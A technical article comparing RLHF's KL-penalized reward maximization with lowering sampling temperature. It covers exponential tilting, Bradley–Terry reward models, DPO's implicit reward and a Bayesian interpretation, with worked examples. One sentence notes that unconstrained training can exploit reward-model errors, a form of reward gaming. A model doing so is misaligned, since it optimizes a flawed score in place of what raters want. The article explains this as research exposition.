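# Reward tilting in RLHF compared with lowering the sampling temperature

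## Background on sampling temperature, learned rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. Sampling temperature is a number that a user sets when generating text from a trained model. Lowering it makes likely words even more likely. Both RLHF and a lower temperature tend to make output less varied, and a popular claim holds that preference training amounts to lowering the temperature.

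The claim came up as a reaction to some odd behaviour in an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* janus, a researcher then at the company Conjecture, asked this model "are bugs real?" many times over and got nearly the same reply each time, with the model often putting more than 99% of its probability on a single next word. People who heard about this asked whether it wasn't just an effective decrease in temperature. janus thought not, and one of the reasons is easy to state. A temperature change keeps options in the same order, and the order had changed. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, OpenAI's earlier davinci model leaned slightly towards 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily towards 97, and the two rankings looked unrelated. (A correction at the top of the post matters here. text-davinci-002 turned out not to be an RLHF model at all; OpenAI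 had used a "similar but slightly different" method on the same human feedback data.)

More recent work calls the idea "distribution sharpening". *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) formally defines the sharpened model as the original distribution raised to a power. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) reasoned that if reinforcement learning only sharpens, then sampling from a sharpened version of the original model should work as well. On maths, coding and science questions, their sampler came close to a model trained by reinforcement learning and sometimes beat it. The result is weaker evidence for pure sharpening than it seems, because different distributions can get similar scores, and the sampler kept a variety across repeated samples that the trained model had lost. The rewards also came from automatic checks of the answer, not from human preferences.

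If training only lowered the temperature, users could reproduce the loss of diversity in the original model by lowering its sampling temperature, and reverse the loss in the trained model by raising it. If training also reorders responses, a higher temperature will restore randomness but not the original distribution. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) argues that changing the temperature and similar settings is unlikely to restore diversity without badly hurting quality.

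### The probability of a whole response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the ones before it:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

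Such products quickly become tiny, so it is easier to add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5, which is a log-probability of −0.69 nats. Three heads in a row have probability 0.125 and log-probability −2.08 nats, three times the value for one head. A 100-token response that averages −1 nat per token has a log-probability of −100 nats. We usually compare the log-probabilities of two responses to the same prompt, because the size of one is not very informative by itself. A gap of 10 nats makes one response about 22,000 times as probable as the other.

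Entropy is the average of minus log-probability over everything a distribution can produce:

$$H(p)=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33, and a two-headed coin has zero. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the effective number of equally likely outcomes, which is 2 for the fair coin and about 1.4 for the 90% coin. A language model has too many possible responses to compute the entropy exactly, but one can estimate it by sampling responses from the model and averaging their negative log-probabilities.

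The third quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

If $\pi$ is the 90% coin and $p$ the fair one, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping them gives 0.51, so the order matters. RLHF puts the model in training first and the fixed model second. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the usual estimate, which is to sample a response from the model in training, add up its token log-probabilities under both models, and subtract. In this order, the divergence is large when the model in training produces responses the fixed model almost never would. It increases much less when the model in training stops producing responses that the fixed model would give. For example, a two-headed coin never lands tails, yet its divergence from the fair coin is only 0.69 nats, whereas the divergence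 in the other order is infinite.

### Temperature, per token and per response

Sampling temperature applies to one token at a time. Before each draw, the sampler raises every next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At $T=0.5$ they become 94% and 6%, and at $T=2$ they become 67% and 33%. At $T=1$ the probabilities stay the same, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches one.

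One can also apply the same operation to complete responses:

$$p_\gamma(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)^{\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=\frac1T.$$

These two procedures generally give different distributions, though Karan and Du say it is a common misconception that they are the same. Multiplying the powered token probabilities does give the powered probability of the whole response, but token-level temperature also rescales the probabilities at every step, by a factor that depends on the text so far. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two distributions agree only when the product of those factors is the same for every response, and there is no reason to expect this of a real language model.

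A toy example from Karan and Du makes the difference concrete. The model writes two tokens, each either a or b, and never writes aa. (Their probabilities add up to 0.9, so the numbers here divide each of them by 0.9.)

| Response | Original model | Whole-response $T=0.5$ | Token-level $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.444 | 0.561 | 0.390 |
| ba | 0.278 | 0.219 | 0.305 |
| bb | 0.278 | 0.219 | 0.305 |
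| Entropy (nats) | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

The most probable response is ab, but the more probable first token is b, because two responses begin with it. The token-level sampler sharpens the choice of first token without regard to what comes after, so lowering its temperature makes ab less likely. In this example, it also slightly raises the entropy of the whole distribution. At $T=0.25$, ab falls to 0.29, below the other two responses at 0.35 each. Whole-response scaling always preserves the order of responses, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe as an advantage in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

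Sampling directly from the whole-response distribution would take too much computation, because the denominator in its formula sums over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting the tail of a draft and accepting or rejecting each rewrite. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates tokens from a simpler distribution and uses weights to correct for the difference along the way. The exact results in this reference are about whole responses and apply only approximately to the familiar temperature setting.

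Neither kind of temperature adds information about which responses are good. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) includes a small test of the effect of this limitation, in which models had to produce random draws that fit a requested distribution. The experiment tried seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts, and none matched fine-tuning's combination of valid output and good fit. High temperatures give more probability to all unlikely outputs, whether or not they are sensible.

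### From preference pairs to a reward

The classic RLHF recipe starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token on a huge body of text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the steps OpenAI followed in its InstructGPT project. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the question-and-answer format by training on roughly 10,000 instructions paired with good responses, mostly written by humans.

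Next, people see two or more responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this stage. The comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $y_1\succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers the first response and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward affect the formula, so adding the same constant to every response for a prompt changes nothing. The size of a gap does carry meaning, because it equals the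 log-odds of the preference.

The Bradley–Terry model comes from matching players in games, where each player meets many others. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, question why it should work for text, since each response appears in very few comparisons. The model also assumes that one score per response can account for every rater's choices. If raters disagree for principled reasons, the gap between two responses' scores is small, just as it would be if the raters were guessing.

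The last step trains the fine-tuned model to earn a high reward (on about 31,000 prompts, in InstructGPT's case). With nothing to hold it back, training can find responses that exploit errors in the reward model, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

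The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference and a small one lets the reward dominate; Slocum and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. They also split the penalty into two parts, which is worth doing here because it shows where log-probability comes in:

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

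The KL penalty has two parts, one that favors varied output and one that favors responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. The objective therefore includes the reference model's log-probability as well as the reward, whatever the reward is. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then normalizes, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty.

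In real models, the reference model is normally the supervised fine-tuned model, not the pretrained one. Comparing a chat model with its pretrained ancestor therefore shows the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the formula describes only the RLHF. Training practice has also changed. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, and notes in his lecture that recipes for tool-using agents are dropping the KL penalty. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, were trained without it. The objective above is at best a loose description of how such models are trained.

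### Different words, same idea

Entropy is convenient because it can be computed from the model's own probabilities, without a judge to decide what a text means. But because it ignores meaning, it can be misleading as a measure of diversity. A model that produces one story in 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of 6.9 nats. A model that produces ten equally likely stories, each with a single wording, has an entropy of 2.3 nats, though most readers would call it more varied.

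The relation between the two kinds of variety is exact if one sorts every response into a group $M$ by its meaning:

$$H(Y)=H(M)+H(Y\mid M).$$

The entropy of the text is the entropy of the ideas plus the average entropy of the wording for a given idea. If the total is low, the ideas must vary little. They may also vary little when the total is high, because the entropy could come entirely from the wording.

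Something similar happens in practice, where samples can differ in wording but share a plot or conclusion. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. DPO fits the same penalized objective directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In both of the samples they print, a Dr. Amelia cares for her ailing father, but hardly a phrase is the same. When janus edited text-davinci-002's answers partway through and let it continue, the wording shifted to fit the edit, and then the text usually drifted back to the same conclusion.

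Measuring how much responses vary in meaning requires a way to group those that mean the same thing. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) sorts the answers sampled for each prompt into clusters and reports the share in the largest cluster. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the median share over 120 prompts was 0.38 before alignment training and 0.97 after. This is a single pair of models, and the aligned one was also much better at the task. Part of the narrowing could therefore come from competence, because a model that answers correctly more often would tend to vary its answers less. A measure of this kind also depends on how finely the clustering divides meanings, a choice that entropy doesn't require.

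## The optimum of KL-regularized reward maximization

The penalized objective can be solved exactly with a few lines of algebra. For a fixed prompt, we drop $x$ from the notation and write $p(y)$ for the reference model's probability of response $y$. Let $\pi$ be any distribution over responses, whether or not a neural network could produce it, and let $J(\pi)$ be the value of the objective.

Suppose, for example, that the reference model has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. D has a reward of $\ln 4\approx1.386$, the others have a reward of zero, and $\beta=1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would then prefer D to any one of the others 80% of the time.

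### Derivation

Start by putting the reward and the penalty under one sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

Now take out a factor of $-\beta$ and move the reward inside the logarithm, using $r/\beta=\log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but $p(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ does not generally sum to one. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

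$$Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Substituting $Z\pi^*(y)$ for the denominator gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence in the second term is zero if $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer, and the maximum of the objective is $\beta\log Z$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this proof in an appendix and credits the result to earlier work.

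Multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizing is called exponential tilting. In the example, the factor is 4 for D and 1 for the rest, so the four weights become 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. Their sum is $Z=11/8$, and the optimum is about (0.364, 0.182, 0.091, 0.364). Its score is $\ln(11/8)\approx0.318$, compared with 0.173 for the unchanged reference model. A policy that always answers D gets the full reward of 1.386 but has a penalty of $\ln 8\approx2.079$, so it scores −0.693.

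*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same answer more intuitively, using a Lagrange multiplier. At the optimum, the quantity $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/p(y))$ must be equal for all responses. If it were larger for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective. In the example, D's higher reward exactly offsets its higher penalty, so the quantity is $1.386-1.068=0.318$ for D and $0+0.318=0.318$ for the other three.

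Fan also lists three conditions for the result: the weight $\beta$ must be positive, $\pi$ may put probability only where $p$ does, and the reward must have an upper bound. The last condition matters if responses can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the reward grows by 1 with every token, $\beta=1$, and the reference model has a 10% chance of stopping after each token. Each extra token multiplies the probability of reaching that length by 0.9 and the tilting factor by about 2.7, so the sum $Z$ is infinite and no optimum exists. Setting a maximum response length bounds the reward, so an optimum exists.

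### Why $Z$ is hard to compute

$Z$ is quick to compute for four responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and $Z$ includes a term for each.

Estimating $Z$ by sampling can fail, because $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference model, and very rare responses can dominate that average. Suppose the reference model gives one response once in a million tries, and that response has a reward of 2 while every other response gets 0. At $\beta=0.1$ its tilting factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so it adds about 485 to $Z$ while all the other responses together add about 1. The optimum gives this response 99.8% of the probability. A sample of 1,000 responses would almost certainly miss it and estimate $Z$ as 1 instead of about 486.

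*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes approximate methods that avoid computing $Z$, including soft best-of-N, which draws $n$ responses from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In the four-response example, it returns D with probability 0.125 for $n=1$, 0.19 for $n=2$ and 0.31 for $n=10$, approaching the exact value of 0.364. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the divergence between the exact optimum and this approximation shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. But the constant in such a bound can be enormous, and in the one-in-a-million case above, even thousands of draws would help very little.

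A model that writes one token at a time needs more than a single $Z$. Let $Z(s)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's ways of finishing the partial text $s$. The optimal next-token probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s)=p(y_t\mid s)\,\frac{Z(s,y_t)}{Z(s)}.$$

For example, if A and B begin with one token and C and D with another, the reference model chooses the C/D token a quarter of the time. Half of the texts that begin with it end as D, so the average tilting factor after that token is $(1+4)/2=2.5$, and the optimal probability of choosing it is $0.25\times2.5/1.375\approx0.455$. The C/D token becomes more likely because of a reward that arrives only at the end of the text. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) derive a recursion for these look-ahead values and train a network to approximate them.

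### Odds, constants and limits

Many consequences of the formula don't require $Z$. Dividing the optimal probability of one response by that of another cancels it:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

The odds between two responses are their reference odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and $\beta$. A third response cannot affect these odds. In the example, A starts out four times as probable as D, but the reward multiplies D's odds relative to A by four, so the two end up equally probable. A, B and C have equal rewards, so they keep their original 4:2:1 ratio even though all three lose probability.

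The optimum depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. If a reward model gives every answer to an easy question the same high score, the optimal policy therefore answers that question just as the reference model does. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward.

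*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the optimum still gives the lower-reward response of two a higher probability if the reference model favours it strongly enough. In the running example, the table shows that D has the highest reward but becomes more probable than A only when $\beta$ falls below 1.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
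| very large | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.364 |
| 0.5 | 0.174 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.696 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.973 |
| near zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As $\beta$ grows, every tilting factor approaches 1, so the optimum approaches the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward. If several responses share the highest reward, they divide the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. For example, if B and D had both earned $\ln 4$, the limit would be 2/3 for B and 1/3 for D. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, however, there is no penalty, and any split between B and D earns the same score.

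If $p(y)$ is zero, then $\pi^*(y)$ is also zero whatever the reward, because the reward only multiplies $p(y)$ by a factor. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so a high enough reward can still make an unlikely response likely, but the less likely the response is under $p$, the higher the reward must be. At $\beta=0.1$, a response whose log-probability under $p$ is 50 nats lower than another's needs a reward 5 higher to become equally likely. Likewise, no finite penalty reduces a positive probability to zero.

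### The least change for a given reward

The tilted form is much older than language models. Statisticians had asked a related question: among all distributions that satisfy some requirement on their averages, which one is closest to a given starting distribution? Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, states the answer as a known theorem and attributes it to Kullback and to Kullback and Khairat, whose joint paper dates from 1966. If the requirement fixes the averages of some functions $f_1,\dots,f_k$, and closeness means KL divergence in the order that RLHF uses, then a distribution that meets it and has the form

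$$q(y)=c\,p(y)\exp\Big(\sum_i t_i f_i(y)\Big)$$

is the closest one. Take the reward as the only function and $t=1/\beta$, and this is the RLHF optimum. The penalized problem and the constrained problem are two ways of asking for the same distribution. One can name a price $\beta$ and see what average reward results, or name the average reward and solve for $\beta$.

Csiszar also gives a version of Pythagoras' theorem for these divergences. If $q$ is the closest distribution and $\pi$ is any other with the same averages, then

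$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

In the running example, fixing the average reward fixes the probability of D, say at 4/11. The tilted distribution achieves this with a divergence of 0.186 nats from the reference model. A policy that keeps D at 4/11 but splits the rest equally among A, B and C earns the same reward, but its divergence from the reference model is 0.284 nats. The extra 0.098 nats is exactly its divergence from the tilted distribution. Among responses with equal reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions rather than evening them out.

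The idea came to sequence models from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a default behaviour. Jaques and colleagues, who trace KL control to work by Todorov in 2007 and by Kappen and Rawlik in 2012, used it to fine-tune networks that generate melodies and molecules. For music, the default was a network trained on existing melodies, and the reward came from rules of music theory.

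They compared this with a simpler method that adds the default network's log-probability to the reward and maximizes the total. The simpler method also favours familiar sequences, but it lacks the entropy part of the KL penalty, so its optimal policy is deterministic. With the rewards of the running example, the totals are −0.69 for A and D, −1.39 for B and −2.08 for C. The simpler method would put all the probability on A, D or a mixture of the two. Because the full penalty includes the entropy term, it gives A and D equal shares and leaves 27% for B and C.

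### Tilting as a Bayesian update

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. For the simplest case, they set $\beta=1$ and assume rewards are never positive, so $e^{r}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. If $r(y)$ is the log-probability that a text $y$ is inoffensive, for instance, tilting gives the distribution of the model's texts conditional on their being inoffensive.

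The running example fits this description after we subtract $\ln 4$ from every reward, which doesn't change the optimum. $e^{r}$ is then 1 for D and 1/4 for the others. Suppose we draw responses from the reference model and keep every D, but keep each A, B or C with probability 1/4. We keep about 34% of the draws, and they follow the tilted distribution exactly. A hard filter is an extreme case, with a reward of zero for acceptable texts and minus infinity for the rest. The acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities.

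Under this reading, training with the penalty is variational inference, which means fitting a model to a posterior that we cannot compute directly. From the derivation, with $\beta=1$, the objective equals $\log Z$ minus the divergence between the current policy and the posterior, so maximizing the objective minimizes that divergence. Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A model can lose variety because its target is narrow or because training misses the target, and only the first follows from the formula.

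They go further and say that the KL penalty explains how such training preserves the diversity of the original model. Training with the penalty does preserve more diversity than training without it, where the optimum keeps only the highest-reward responses, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. But how much diversity it preserves depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.25$, the posterior in the example gives D 97% of the probability, and it is just as valid a posterior as the one at $\beta=1$.

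The reward is also evidence only in a loose sense. A reward gap is the log-odds of a preference, so with $\beta=0.1$ the update raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, as if ten independent observations had all favored the same response. The rules of probability don't determine this exponent. Fan therefore describes a generalized Bayes update with a "pseudo-likelihood", and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

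### Every policy is a tilt

The formula turns a reward into a policy. Solving it for the reward gives the inverse:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) rests on this step. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry model, and the predicted preference becomes

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{p(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{p(y_2)}\right).$$

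Rafailov and colleagues replace $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and adjust that model until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible, without ever computing $Z$. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/p)$ is the model's implicit reward. In the running example it is 1.068 for D and −0.318 for the others. These values differ from the original rewards by a constant, so the gap between D and the others is still $\ln 4$. If the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each family of rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt has exactly one member of this form, the one for which $Z=1$.

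Yang and colleagues dispute that DPO and RLHF always have the same objective. They argue that the substitution is valid only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability. The algebra doesn't seem to require this. In the running example at $\beta=2$, the optimum gives A twice the probability of D, yet the implicit reward of D still exceeds that of A by $2\ln 2=\ln 4$, and the formula still correctly predicts that raters choose D 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that a falling DPO loss shows only that the model favours the preferred responses more than the reference model did, and that it may still give the wrong response the higher probability.

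The inversion works for any policy $\pi$ that gives positive probability to the same responses as $p$, however $\pi$ was produced. For any positive $\beta$, the reward $\beta\log(\pi/p)$ has the tilting factor $\pi/p$. Multiplying this factor by $p$ gives $\pi$, and $Z$ is 1, so $\pi$ is the exact optimum for that reward. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, apply this to a model that has had no further training. They add a line to the prompt that lists attributes such as "Direct" or "Concise", and treat the log-ratio of the model's probabilities with and without the line as an implicit reward. They then choose the attributes whose implicit reward best fits a user's past preferences.

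We therefore learn nothing about a trained model from the fact that it is a tilt of its reference model. It would also be one after supervised fine-tuning or a change of prompt, or if training had stopped well short of the optimum for the intended reward. We also can't infer from the form whether output will become more or less varied. The next table gives three very different distributions over the four responses and the reward that makes each optimal at $\beta=1$.

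| Chosen distribution over A, B, C, D | Reward that produces it |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.69, 0, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.66, −3.22, −2.53, −2.53 |
| 0.125, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | −1.39, −0.69, 0.69, 1.39 |

The first distribution is uniform, and the second puts almost all its probability on one response. The third has the same four probabilities as the reference model in a different order, so its entropy is unchanged, but the most likely response is now D instead of A. All three come from the same formula with the same $\beta$, and they differ only in how the reward lines up with the reference model's probabilities. Lowering the whole-response temperature corresponds to the case where the reward is the reference model's own log-probability.

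## Temperature scaling as a reward equal to log-probability

Suppose the reward is a multiple $b$ of the reference model's own log-probability, $r(y)=b\log p(y)$. The tilting factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is then $p(y)^{b/\beta}$, and the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,p(y)^{b/\beta}}{Z}=\frac{p(y)^{\gamma}}{Z},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{b}{\beta},\qquad T=\frac{1}{\gamma}=\frac{\beta}{\beta+b}.$$

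This is temperature scaling of whole responses. With $b=1$ and $\beta=1$, the exponent is 2 and the temperature is 0.5. In the running example, squaring and renormalizing the reference probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 gives about (0.727, 0.182, 0.045, 0.045). At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting in RLHF, the exponent is 11 and the temperature is about 0.09. A response that is 2.7 times as probable as another under the reference model then becomes about 60,000 times as probable.

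The temperature depends only on the ratio $b/\beta$. A reward with $b=0.1$ at $\beta=0.1$ also gives a temperature of 0.5, so a reward that rises slowly with log-probability can sharpen the distribution a lot if $\beta$ is small.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ are $(p(y_1)/p(y_2))^b$, so $b$ measures how strongly raters favor more probable text. At $b=1$, the odds equal the probability ratio, and raters would choose A over D 80% of the time. Whole texts can differ in probability by far more than A and D do. For a gap of 10 nats in log-probability, raters would pick the less probable text about once in 22,000 comparisons at $b=1$, but 27% of the time at $b=0.1$.

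A negative $b$ rewards improbable text and raises the temperature. With $b=-0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the temperature is 2 and the example becomes (0.369, 0.261, 0.185, 0.185). At $b=-\beta$ the exponent is zero and every response is equally likely. If $b$ is below $-\beta$, the exponent is negative and reverses the order of the responses' probabilities, which no positive temperature can do.

### When the two operations coincide

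For a given prompt and $\beta$, tilting by a reward gives the same distribution as temperature scaling only if the reward is a constant plus a multiple of base log-probability on every possible response. The constant cancels when we normalize, so any reward of this form works. To see that no other reward does, set the two distributions equal, divide by $p(y)$ and take logarithms:

$$\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}=\frac{p(y)^{\gamma}}{Z_\gamma}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(y)=\beta(\gamma-1)\log p(y)+\beta\log\frac{Z}{Z_\gamma}.$$

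Here $Z_\gamma$ is the sum of $p(y)^\gamma$ over all responses. The last term is the same for every response, so a plot of reward against base log-probability must be a straight line with slope $\beta(\gamma-1)$.

The original reward in the running example fails this test. C and D are equally probable, so every temperature keeps them equal, but the reward is $\ln 4$ for D and 0 for C. A reward can also fail when it follows the base model's order. Suppose the rewards for A, B, C and D are 2, 0.5, 0 and 0. At $\beta=1$, the resulting odds of A against B correspond to an exponent of 3.2 and the odds of B against C to an exponent of 1.7, so no single temperature produces both.

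With only two responses of unequal probability, any reward is a linear function of log-probability, because a straight line goes through any two points. Examples with two options, such as a yes-or-no question answered in one word, therefore can't distinguish preference training from a temperature change, unless the reward reverses which response is more likely, which takes a negative exponent.

The log-probability must also be that of the reference model and cover the whole response. If the reward is instead $b \log q(y)$ for some other model $q$, the optimum is $p(y)\,q(y)^{b/\beta}$ after normalizing. This could happen if raters prefer responses that are more probable under the pretrained model, while the reference is a fine-tuned one. Averaging the log-probability over tokens also breaks the equivalence, unless all responses have the same length. For example, a 10-token response at −1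 nat per token has a total log-probability of −10, while a 100-token response at −0.5 nats per token has a total of −50. Lowering the temperature therefore favours the short response, whereas a reward equal to the average favours the long one.

Even if the reward is linear in log-probability for every prompt, the slope may differ between prompts, and then no single temperature matches the reward's effect on all of them. Suppose the slope is 0.1 on factual questions and 0.5 on requests for stories. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponents are 2 and 6, so factual questions need a temperature of 0.5 and story requests need about 0.17.

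### Tempering and tilting together

A reward that isn't on a straight line can still contain some multiple of log-probability. If $r(y)=b\log p(y)+s(y)$, the optimum is proportional to $p(y)^{1+b/\beta}e^{s(y)/\beta}$, which tempers the reference model and then tilts it by whatever remains of the reward. Wang and colleagues study this combination as a two-parameter family,

$$\pi_{\alpha,\beta}(y)\propto p(y)^{\alpha}\exp(\beta\, r(y)).$$

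Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value gives the reward more influence. They show that adding $(\alpha-1)\log p$ to the reward is the same as leaving the reward alone and tempering the reference model. The proof takes one line, where $p_\alpha$ is the tempered reference model:

$$(\alpha-1)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=H(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\alpha)+\log\sum_y p(y)^\alpha.$$

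The final sum doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the two problems have the same solution.

The order of tempering and tilting matters. With the original reward of $\ln 4$ for D and a KL weight of 1, squaring the reference probabilities and then tilting gives (0.64, 0.16, 0.04, 0.16). Tilting first and then squaring gives (0.43, 0.11, 0.03, 0.43), because squaring also doubles the effect of the reward. The second result is what a user gets by lowering the whole-response temperature of a trained model.

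Slocum and colleagues get the second kind of tempering by giving the entropy part of the KL penalty its own weight, $\eta$. They keep $\beta$ as the weight on the part that favours text with high probability under the reference model. The optimum is then proportional to $p(y)^{\beta/\eta}e^{r(y)/\eta}$, which is the ordinary RLHF optimum at temperature $\eta/\beta$. With no reward, the optimum is the reference model scaled to that same temperature.

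In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best weight $\alpha$ on the base log-probability depended heavily on the reward's accuracy. They combined LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with an artificial reward whose accuracy they controlled, and fitted the weights on both terms using 200 multiple-choice science questions. Sampling from the model alone got 63.4% right, and always taking its most likely answer got 66.1%. With a very accurate reward, the best $\alpha$ was close to zero, which flattens the reference model almost completely, so the answer depended almost entirely on the reward. With a moderately accurate reward, the best $\alpha$ was larger. Once the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the best weight on the reward became negative.

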